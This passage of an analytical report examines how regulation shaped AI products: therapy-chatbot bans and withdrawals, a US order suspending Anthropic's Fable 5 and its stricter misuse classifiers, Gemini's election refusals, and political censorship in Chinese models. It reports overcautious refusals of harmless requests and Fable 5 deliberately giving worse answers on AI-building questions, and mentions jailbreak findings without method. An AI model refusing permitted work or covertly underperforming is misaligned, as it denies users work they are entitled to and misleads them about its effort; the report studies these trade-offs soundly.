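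This is relabelling, and the Associated Press mentioned no change to the chatbot itself. The relabelling still serves part of the law's purpose, since someone looking for a counsellor is less likely to mistake the panda for one. Stephan's defence, "we're not diagnosing", covers only one of the three things the Act counts as therapy. If the panda improves its users' mental health, as Earkick presumably hopes, Earkick depends on the self-help exemption.

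Other companies told the Associated Press that they would change nothing until the law was clearer. Nobody seems to have counted how many apps blocked Illinois, reworded their claims or waited.

Slingshot AI also later changed how it described its app, Ash. In slides for the FDA, which regulates medical devices, it called Ash a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles such as stress, and by May 2026 Ash's App Store page advertised motivation, accountability and reflection. The Illinois law may have contributed, but medical device rules gave the company the same reason to drop the word "therapy".

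### Ash and the British medical-device question

Ash launched in Britain in July 2025 and left in January 2026. Slingshot told British users that the app would no longer be available because of concerns that it broke regulations, according to STAT's health technology newsletter (Aguilar, 2026, *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?*).

Whether a product is a medical device in Britain depends mainly on whether its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating an illness. Device makers must show that their products are safe and perform as claimed, which takes time and money. In the US, companies often argue that their apps are only for wellness, but Aguilar reported that British rules leave little room for this argument.

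Slingshot's chief executive told users that there was no "clear regulatory pathway for wellbeing products like ours", according to slides by Coder, a board member of the Society for Digital Mental Health, which favours purpose-built apps. Coder also writes that Slingshot had talked to regulators for months and that the withdrawal did not follow a safety failure. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in Britain, does not appear to have published anything about Ash, so only the company's side of those talks is public.

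A pathway existed for medical devices. Slingshot had no dependable way to sell Ash as anything else, and because it had launched the app as AI "designed for therapy", it would have struggled to argue that Ash had no medical purpose. No regulator has publicly settled whether Ash was a device. If it was, Slingshot was right to stop selling it without meeting the device rules, but if it wasn't, the withdrawal was defensive and went beyond what the law required.

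Ten months later, the MHRA still had not settled its general position. According to MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), some of the chatbots that people use for their mental health may be medical devices and others may not. The press release, from 23 November, announced the opening of a sandbox in which companies and the regulator together test ways to evaluate the companies' products. The wider programme runs until autumn 2028 (MHRA newsletter, 2026), so a company that wants a firm answer may wait a long time.

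OpenAI met the same problem with ChatGPT Health, which works with users' health records. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, reported that OpenAI launched it in the US in January 2026 but held it back from Britain and the EU until it had dealt with extra compliance measures. Ordinary ChatGPT, which will also discuss a user's symptoms, stayed available. OpenAI markets the health version as not for diagnosis, but *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School, notes that a maker's claim about intended use isn't enough to escape FDA regulation either.

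### Regulation, safety or money

Two other therapy chatbots closed altogether in 2025. One was Woebot, which guided people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. It shut down about a month before the Illinois ban, so the ban cannot have caused the closure. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed cost and difficulty (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*). She also said that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it (STAT, 2025, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*).

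Yara AI closed in November 2025, and its co-founder Joe Braidwood gave safety as the reason. He wrote that AI becomes "dangerous" when someone in crisis turns to it, although nothing alarming had happened on Yara. Other facts in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) complicate this explanation. Yara had raised less than $1 million, had a few thousand users at most and ran out of money in July. Braidwood said the Illinois law then made fundraising harder, because investors would want proof that the company wasn't going to "sleepwalk into liability". He also said his own worries had made him reluctant to pitch to an interested investor.

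| Product | What happened | Reason the company gave | Likely role of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | Closed, summer 2025 | Cost and difficulty | Large, but not the Illinois law |
| Ash in Illinois | Blocked, by September 2025 | The state ban | Decisive |
| Yara AI | Closed, November 2025 | Safety | Partial, alongside safety and lack of money |
| ChatGPT Health in Britain and the EU | Not launched with the US version, January 2026 | Extra compliance work | Decisive for the delay |
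| Ash in Britain | Withdrawn, January 2026 | No clear route for wellbeing apps | Probably decisive |

Before it closed, Yara responded to the Illinois law by redesigning its product to have one mode for everyday emotional support and another that steered people in crisis towards human help as quickly as possible. Lawmakers would presumably prefer this change to a new slogan, but a company gets no credit for it in a state that bans AI therapy outright.

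### Where Ash's users went

Slingshot's researchers surveyed former British users of Ash in February and March 2026. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026) reports where 393 of them turned for emotional support after the withdrawal.

| Source of support | Used at all | Relied on most |
|---|---|---|
| General AI tools such as ChatGPT | 40% | 27% |
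| Friends, family or partner | 34% | 16% |
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Another wellbeing app | 18% | 5% |
| Private therapist | 16% | 8% |
| National Health Service (NHS) | 15% | 5% |

*The table leaves out less common sources, such as books and online forums.*

The paper emphasises the right-hand column, in which only 13% relied mainly on a professional. The left-hand column is more favourable to the policy, because between 16% and 31% saw a private therapist or used the NHS at least once, depending on how much the two groups overlap. About 60% felt their access to support had got worse. Those who had sought no help since the withdrawal were the most likely to report feeling worse than usual, but the researchers don't know how they felt beforehand.

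The survey is weak evidence that the withdrawal pushed people towards general chatbots. Nobody asked users what else they used while they still had Ash, so some may have been talking to ChatGPT all along. The MHRA cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. That figure covers any use at any time, so it isn't strictly comparable with the survey's 40%, but it suggests many former Ash users would have been talking to a general chatbot anyway.

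Only 5.3% of the people invited replied, and they had used Ash for a median of ten sessions, against two for those who didn't reply. Slingshot sent the invitation and mentioned in it that the results would inform its policy work, so people who wanted the app back had a reason to answer. Four of the five authors worked for the company. They acknowledge most of these problems and say that the data can't show cause and effect. Even so, Coder's slides present the survey's 27% and 26% as the outcome of the withdrawal. The survey covers only Britain, and nobody seems to have done the same for Illinois.

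### Whether the replacement is less safe

The shift to general chatbots matters most if they are more dangerous than the apps people lost. Stamatis and colleagues cite studies in which general chatbots often failed to recognise a mental health crisis or respond well to one. Their evidence for Ash is a company analysis of more than 20,000 conversations, in which its suicide safeguards worked as designed, and several trials without a comparison group. Aguilar (2025) reported that a 300-person trial of Ash was poorly received.

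These results aren't directly comparable, and Slingshot produced much of the evidence on its own app. The survey didn't measure safety. Among the users who wrote comments, 62 thought general AI was worse than Ash and 43 found it adequate or about as good. A fair test would give both kinds of chatbot the same crisis conversations and have clinicians rate the answers without knowing which kind wrote them.

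The rate of harm from chatbots in general is uncertain. An August 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine*, described in SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), identified 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots in 119 papers. It could not establish how often problems such as flattery or invented facts occur, or how they affect users.

An app with trained crisis responses is probably safer than one without, but makers of general chatbots have added safeguards too, so the gap may be small. The scale of use is easier to compare. OpenAI has said that more than a million people a week express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, so most of the risk was probably outside Ash, whatever Illinois and Britain did about it.

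### What lawmakers wanted, and what a careful developer can do

The Illinois Act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Ash advertised itself as therapy with no therapist, the kind of product lawmakers wanted to remove, so its exit from Illinois was the result they intended. Both chambers passed the Act unanimously, according to IDFPR (2025). State representative Barbara Hernandez, quoted by Illinois House Democrats (2025), compared AI therapy to a patient with stomach pain getting a diagnosis from someone who was only pretending to be a doctor.

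Mario Treto Jr., the head of IDFPR, told the Associated Press that therapy requires empathy, clinical judgement and ethical responsibility, which AI can't yet replicate. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws on behalf of social workers, rejected the argument that chatbots can make up for the shortage of therapists, and called offering a bot to someone with suicidal thoughts a "privileged position". Social workers have a professional interest in keeping therapy for licensed people, but the danger is real. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old whose chatbot had claimed to be a licensed therapist.

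Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth College, raised the best objection to the Act, which is that Illinois gives a developer no clear way to prove that its app is safe and effective. His team published the first known randomised trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment in March 2025. Patients with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used the chatbot, Therabot, had meaningfully milder symptoms after eight weeks than those who didn't. A person monitored every exchange and stepped in when an answer was harmful or departed from the evidence. Jacobson also wants larger studies and more caution from the industry.

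The Act's text supports him. It makes no exception for research, good trial results or chatbots that the FDA has authorised. Supervision would not help either, because a licensed professional may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Offering Therabot to patients in Illinois, with the same human monitoring as in the trial, would apparently break the law. Spending millions on a trial gives a company no advantage under the Act, whereas a company that spends nothing can stay in Illinois by calling its product self-care.

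An evidence requirement would fix this, but it would be expensive to meet. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues argue in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* that any language model that works like a therapist should count as a medical device, which would include general chatbots. The consumer group Public Citizen, in its newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, wants at least two randomised trials before a therapy chatbot goes on sale. Slingshot might be able to pay for those trials with the $93 million it has raised, but Yara could not have.

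The federal route is also untested. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026) reports that none of the 1,614 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised by 29 September 2026 was a generative AI product for mental health. An FDA advisory committee discussed such products in November 2025, but the agency has published no guidance on them since.

### Enforcement and the new state laws

IDFPR does not appear to have announced any fine or order under the Act. The firms that left or changed their wording did so because of the risk of enforcement, and those that waited seem to have faced no penalty so far. If that continues, more firms will probably conclude that waiting is safe, as New York's employers apparently did.

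Other states have copied the ban anyway. In September 2025 the Associated Press named only Illinois and Nevada, where fines can reach $15,000, as states that had banned AI therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists seven as of November 2026, adding Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counts six states with laws on the subject. He leaves out Colorado and Maine but includes Utah, which allows therapy chatbots if they protect users' health data and disclose that they aren't human. Moen makes a mental health app, and he lists only laws he could read in an official source.

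He also counts 12 laws in 11 states on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or role-play. The laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to refer people in crisis to help. Companies can comply without leaving the state, and the laws cover some products that the therapy bans do not.

Pennsylvania acted directly against false claims, suing Character.AI in May 2026 over characters that posed as licensed doctors. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that when a reporter then tested other sites, chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted.

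## Claude Fable 5: withdrawn for everyone, returned with broader refusals

Slingshot could obey the Illinois law by blocking a single state, but Anthropic had no such option in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to keep its two newest AI models from all foreign nationals, wherever they were. An internet connection shows a user's rough location but not their nationality, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order 18 days later. One of the models, Claude Fable 5, then came back with a new filter that blocked more harmless requests than before.

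### The filters at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, one model with two sets of safeguards, on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure, while anyone could use Fable 5. Anthropic said at the launch that the model was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws, and at some kinds of biology, to help attackers do serious harm.

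To prevent this, Anthropic runs Fable 5 with classifiers, which here are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. A flagged request goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. This fallback, as Anthropic calls it, is milder than a refusal because the user still gets an answer, but someone who chose Fable 5 for a hard job gets the weaker model instead.

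At launch the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. Anthropic told customers that it had made them stricter than ideal to release the model sooner, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. It hardly tried to separate good biology and chemistry requests from bad ones, and sent most requests in both fields to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

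Fable 5 also gave deliberately worse answers to questions about building powerful AI models, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Users complained about hidden safeguards, and Anthropic apologised in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on 11 June. Anthropic called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff" and promised a visible fallback.

### An order about nationality

The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no specifics. Anthropic understood that the government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way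 around one of Fable 5's filters.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. But blocking foreign internet addresses, as some American newspapers had blocked European ones, would not have worked, because the order covered a French student in Boston but not an American on holiday in Paris. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Other AI companies could face the same problem, and a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, tells them to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

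The invented firm in the first section could sort its 1,000 items for $300 each, but Anthropic had no way to sort its users that evening at any price, and it could hardly ignore a national security order. The withdrawal therefore went beyond the order's text, but it was the only lawful response available that night.

The withdrawal lasted until the end of the month, which is harder to explain. Anthropic could in principle have readmitted Americans who proved their citizenship, but apparently didn't. It may have expected a quick settlement, or seen little point in building passport checks for an order it was trying to get lifted.

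Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks officials got what they wanted. Their "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included", he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*. Some of the evidence fits this. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. And when Mythos 5 partly returned on 26 June, it went to more than 100 American companies and agencies that the government had approved. If nationality had been the only concern, an American company could presumably have kept using the model with its American staff. If Swire is right, the shutdown went further than the order's wording required, but no further than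 officials intended.

### Whether the order had good grounds

The administration said it feared that hostile actors could get past the guardrails against malicious use. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Officials don't appear to have published a technical case, so most of what the public knows about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic. The company was a party to the dispute, had a product to sell and, as Bove notes, was preparing a stock market listing.

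Anthropic said the researchers got only routine defensive security work out of Fable 5, and that several weaker models could do the same, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It argued that if governments recalled models over findings this small, no leading company could release anything. It also said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the order is harder to justify, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

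One disclosure from the launch slightly supports the government's case. Anthropic had acknowledged that Britain's AI Security Institute, in a short period of testing, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method that opens up a wide range of forbidden uses at once. Nobody had completed one, and there is no public sign that this work influenced the order, but a cautious official could reasonably have worried about what would follow the first small gap.

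Outside security experts mostly opposed the order. Dozens of them signed an open letter asking the government to lift it, because it took a tool away from people who find and fix software flaws before attackers use them. Stokel-Walker gives the example of Mozilla, which makes Firefox and found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Swire compared the order to the export restrictions of the early 1990s, when the US treated encryption software as a munition, and noted that many of those rules were loosened later in the decade. He thought that cutting off allies' banks and power companies would hurt American security too.

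Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had worked in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", according to the law firm Steptoe. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That dispute is a reason to suspect that a grudge led to the order, but it isn't proof.

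### The filter that came with the return

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Under the terms Steptoe lists, Anthropic would search its own products for weaknesses, tell officials about misuse and involve them in planning later releases. It had also worked closely with the government to train a new classifier.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. It also says the downside is "flagging benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging tasks". As before, those requests go to Opus 4.8.

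The 99% figure applies to one known technique, not to harmful requests in general. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* makes this criticism, adding that the model keeps the ability and that a filter tuned to one technique does nothing about techniques nobody has found yet. Anthropic agrees that people will find more techniques. But the filter did address the report that had alarmed the government.

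This makes the new filter a better example of defensive behaviour than the withdrawal. By Anthropic's own account, the technique gave nobody a dangerous ability, yet the company blocked it and accepted more mistaken refusals in ordinary programming. It also had another motive, since it believes that blocking some harmless requests makes the harmful ones harder to reach.

### The safety margin

A filter that starts blocking only where requests become ambiguous will miss some dangerous ones that are worded to look innocent. Anthropic therefore starts blocking earlier, among requests that are probably fine. It calls this zone the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage when somebody finds a gap in the filter, because a small gap usually lets through only requests in the margin, which are of little use to an attacker. Anthropic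 classes the Amazon finding as a gap of this kind.

A filter with a safety margin can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people send a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the filter catches 99% of the harmful ones but wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It stops 990 harmful requests and 49,950 harmless ones, so about 98% of what it blocks is harmless. The table shows how this changes with a more precise filter.

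| Share of harmless requests wrongly blocked | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 990 | 990 | 990 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 49,950 | 9,990 | 999 |
| Harmless share of everything blocked | 98% | 91% | 50% |

As with flagged bank transfers, most of what the filter stops is harmless because harmful requests are so rare. A user whose request falls back has therefore probably done nothing wrong, even if the filter is good.

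Suppose the filter could instead block only 1% of harmless requests and catch 95% of harmful ones. Compared with this setting, the wider margin in the first column catches 40 more harmful requests and blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 harmless requests for each extra harmful one caught. If one of the 40 would have led to an attack on a hospital's network, the extra blocking is well worth it, particularly as the blocked users still get an answer from Opus 4.8. If rival models would answer the same 40 requests, the extra blocking achieves almost nothing.

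Anthropic doesn't weigh missed requests against wrongful refusals as the public would. After June, one missed request could lead to another shutdown, while irritating a thousand programmers might lose it a few subscriptions. Banks that file defensive reports are in much the same position, except that Anthropic's customers notice wrongful refusals and can leave.

### What the measurements show

Anthropic has not published the share of harmless requests that its classifiers block, which the calculation requires. Its 5% figure is an upper limit on the share of sessions that trigger a classifier, and a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of triggering a classifier, a 5% session rate would mean that about one request in 400 triggered one.

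Outsiders have measured the effect on particular tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects results from two testing companies, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, on Fable 5 as Anthropic first launched it. After the model returned, the AI company Mercor reran its tests for *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. The BridgeMind project also reran its coding test, BridgeBench, and the blog rentierdigital.xyz reports the results.

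| Tester | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | June launch | About 8% of tasks fell back, mostly science questions |
| Vals AI | June launch | Nearly 100% refusal on biology and cybersecurity questions |
| Mercor | July return | 54.8% on software tasks, roughly 10 points below June; other professional tasks almost unchanged |
| BridgeMind | July return | 9 of 12 debugging tasks rerouted; debugging score down from 86.2 to 25.9 |

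Rerouting alone explains the sharp fall in the BridgeMind result, because the test gave zero to every task that went to Opus 4.8. Even if the three remaining tasks had gone as well as before, the average would have been about 22. A real user would have received Opus 4.8's attempt. Twelve tasks are also far too few to estimate how often ordinary debugging is rerouted.

Mercor's figures are more useful. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on the same software tasks, so Fable 5 was still ahead but had lost about half its lead.

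An average over all sessions also doesn't show which users are most affected. Someone who uses Fable 5 to draft letters may never see a fallback, while a biologist in June would have seen one almost every time. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found at launch that Fable 5 sent his routine work on investigating and detecting attacks to Opus 4.8, according to a CSO article copied on longform.social. The filter seemed to him to react to the subject of cybersecurity rather than to signs of bad intent.

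### How much the order caused

Much of the overblocking predated the model's return. Anthropic chose the biology filter for its own reasons before the launch, and on the day of the order it wrote of its filters that "many users have complained that they are overly broad". The Vals AI and Artificial Analysis figures and Lee's experience also predate the return.

There is good evidence, however, that the order caused the extra fallbacks in coding in July. The increase came with the new classifier and appeared almost entirely in software tasks, and Anthropic said to expect it. On 9 June the company had promised to reduce false positives as quickly as it could, but in July it accepted more of them. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also describes the additional limits as a response to the US government's concerns.

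Without the order, Anthropic would probably still have acted on the Amazon report, since it runs bug bounties to find such gaps. It might have trained a narrower filter if its two main models had not been offline while it worked, though nobody outside the company can say how much narrower.

Users' impressions are a poor guide to what changed after the return. Some complained in July that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions, which it had been doing since June. A lawyer writing for Steptoe had seen it refuse routine patent questions because the patents covered drugs, and thought it "even touchier than before" after the return. There is no evidence of a new biology filter in July, so people may have been paying more attention.

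### Looser filters since August

Anthropic relaxed the biology filter first. On 7 August it announced that it had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork mostly went through. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of new molecules still fell back, by then to a newer model, Opus 5, so professional drug researchers gained little. Opus 5 also has a cybersecurity filter, which triggers less often than Fable 5's did, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

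The cybersecurity filter followed on 1 September with a new version of the model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives. In the example above, that reduction would lower the number of harmless requests blocked from 49,950 to 19,980, but 95% of blocked requests would still be harmless.

The 60% comes partly from more accurate filters and partly from a change of policy. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code that exploits them. Two months after the government lifted its controls, the company was openly allowing defensive work that its filters had been treating as too risky. The government does not appear to have objected, which suggests that the wide safety margin in July was not a lasting condition of the deal.

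The filter still measurably lowered performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computing tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, scored 60.9%, a difference of between three and four tasks. Anthropic blames the gap on an earlier, less precise version of its cybersecurity safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that the tasks, which include physics simulation and formal proofs, have nothing to do with cybersecurity. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could account for part of the difference.

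Commercial pressure probably sped up the changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the interventions as one of developers' main complaints about Anthropic. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly for this reason. He profits when customers spread their work across models, but his account is consistent with Anthropic advertising the looser filters.

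Anthropic has also begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to settle in advance which gaps in safeguards matter. It would rate each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first. If the government promised not to act against companies over low-scoring gaps, the scale would work as a safe harbour and give them less reason to refuse far more than necessary. The scale is still a proposal, and the companies drafting it would benefit from it.

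The order also affected OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Around the time Fable 5 returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved, then opened it to the public later in July. OpenAI objected to the arrangement becoming "the long-term default". Most Americans had to wait weeks for the model along with everyone else, as Europeans often had for earlier models.

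Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, keeps strong cybersecurity and biology filters, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For professionals, Anthropic is relying more on checking who the user is. Security teams and biomedical researchers can apply to its recently expanded verification programmes and, if accepted, use Mythos with fewer restrictions. Anthropic could not sort users like this on the evening of 12 June, and now does so for a few organisations at a time. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to organisations in the United States, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over which foreign ones it could admit.

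## Chatbots that decline political questions

In 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini stopped answering questions about elections, including simple questions about how to vote. Anthropic's filters at least pass a blocked request to a weaker model.

### Google's election block

In February 2024 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister in India, accused Gemini of breaking Indian law with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The next month, TechCrunch reported, the government told technology firms to get its approval before releasing new AI models. After investors and start-up founders protested, the government said the restriction applied to significant platforms. On 12 March, in a post about India's coming general election, Google announced that it was restricting Gemini's election answers "out of an abundance of caution".

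Google had chosen this policy before its dispute with the Indian government, though the dispute may have affected the timing. Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* (2024) reports that Google said in December 2023 that it would limit election answers around the world. CNBC's *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the March changes followed the company's existing plan.

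The block applied well beyond India. When Tech Monitor asked Gemini "how do I register to vote in the UK", it suggested trying Google Search. In July 2024 Gemini declined questions about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and Google told Fox that Gemini was "responding as intended".

Google had good reason to worry about mistakes. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* describes tests before three German state elections in September 2024. The Gemini chatbot blocked election questions very effectively, but the block did not apply to Gemini's API for developers. When the researchers used the API, 45% of Gemini's answers were inaccurate before the first two elections and 60% before the third.

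### Answers, links and a missing winner in 2026

By the 2026 midterms, Google had reversed the policy in the United States. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) announced that the Gemini app and Google's AI search features would give voters official polling places and registration deadlines, and live results from the Associated Press. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude were also opening up to election questions.

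The reversal did not cover every country. A day after Google's announcement, Jornal Já's *Eleições 2026* (2026) reported that Gemini was still restricting answers about candidates and voting dates in Brazil, weeks before a general election. Google cited the risk of outdated or false information. Google may have lacked the kind of official data feed in Brazil that it had in the US.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation, tested six AI models in June, before Google's announcement. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports the answers each model gave to 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 84% of the English questions accurately and completely, second to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 89%. Across the six models, 71% of answers were accurate and complete and 29% were incomplete, outdated or wrong,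 so there can have been hardly any refusals. But ISD tested Gemini through the API, where the German tests had shown that Google's block might not apply. ISD's results therefore show how well Gemini could answer in June, but not whether the app allowed those answers.

Google's search engine had meanwhile adopted a less obvious kind of refusal. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by the American pro-democracy group States United, compared ChatGPT with the AI summaries above Google's search results. From about 2 February 2026, Google often replaced its summaries on election questions with a bare list of links. Spot checks suggested that it still provided summaries on other subjects. Before the change, 55.6% of the summaries mentioned the state's official election website, and afterwards none did. This overstates the loss, because a bare list has no text that could recommend a site, and the lists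 still included between one and two links to state government sites on average.

The change brought no measurable gain in accuracy. In autumn 2025, 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained factual errors. In early 2026 the researchers found no errors from either, although ChatGPT was still writing full answers. When they asked Google's AI why the format had changed, its reply mentioned accuracy and making search more profitable. A chatbot is a poor source on its maker's business decisions, and a change made mainly for money would probably have covered other subjects too.

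On 28 October, people noticed that AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine, would name Trump as the winner of the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections but would not name Joe Biden as the winner in 2020, referring them to official records instead. *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026) reported that the separate Gemini app named Biden the same day. Google blamed a "technology gap", according to *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026). Critics suspected Google of trying to please Trump, who still disputes the 2020 result though courts have repeatedly rejected his claims.

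Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, collects evidence on both sides. Users in Britain, France and Canada got a normal answer, and Google did not explain why. Google did say that AI Mode checks election answers against news coverage, Associated Press results or historical records, and that this check had failed for 2020 and for the 2022 Senate races. The first screenshot to circulate fits that account. It showed AI Mode refusing to say whether Lisa Murkowski, a senator last elected in 2022, was up for re-election, which Google would have had little political reason to hide. By the evening AI Mode was naming Biden again. Molloy guesses that the system declined whenever its check failed, but nobody outside Google can confirm this.

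### Questions about China

Chinese law does restrict chatbots' political answers. The 2023 measures on generative AI forbid content that incites subversion or separatism or harms "the nation's image". Many services must pass a security assessment before release, and the internet regulator can fine or close companies that break its rules.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to each of nine models, asking each question 100 times. They drew the questions from events that the government had censored on social media, from human rights reports, and from Wikipedia pages that it had blocked. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese.

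| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | about 36% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 8% |
| Five American models | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

The Chinese models also wrote shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals. BaiChuan's answers averaged 172 characters. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

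Pan and Xu warn that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused these differences, because Chinese models also differ in their training data, resources and customers. In their tests, each model refused at fairly similar rates in Chinese and English, so the language of the question explains only part of the gap. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 measures took effect, refused least. This fits regulation as the cause, but ChatGLM is only one model, and it also came from a university.

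A newer study, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), first tested whether Chinese and American models differ in how they handle political requests in general. The gap between their refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points wider for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. With only eight models, that could easily be chance. Randomly shuffling the "Chinese" and "American" labels produces a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time, and the difference disappears without GPT-4o and Gemini.

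The researchers then wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government.

| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy such as the US | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86% refused | 24% | 29% |
| American | 23% refused | 0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi, for example, offered a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in Chinese cities. The results are compatible with Pan and Xu's, because Pan and Xu asked only about China.

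American models also became more cautious about China, although Chinese law does not bind their developers in the same way. They may have learned this caution from their training data, or from training to avoid requests that could put a user in danger. Chinese regulation therefore probably doesn't explain all of the 62-point difference between China and foreign countries in the Chinese models.

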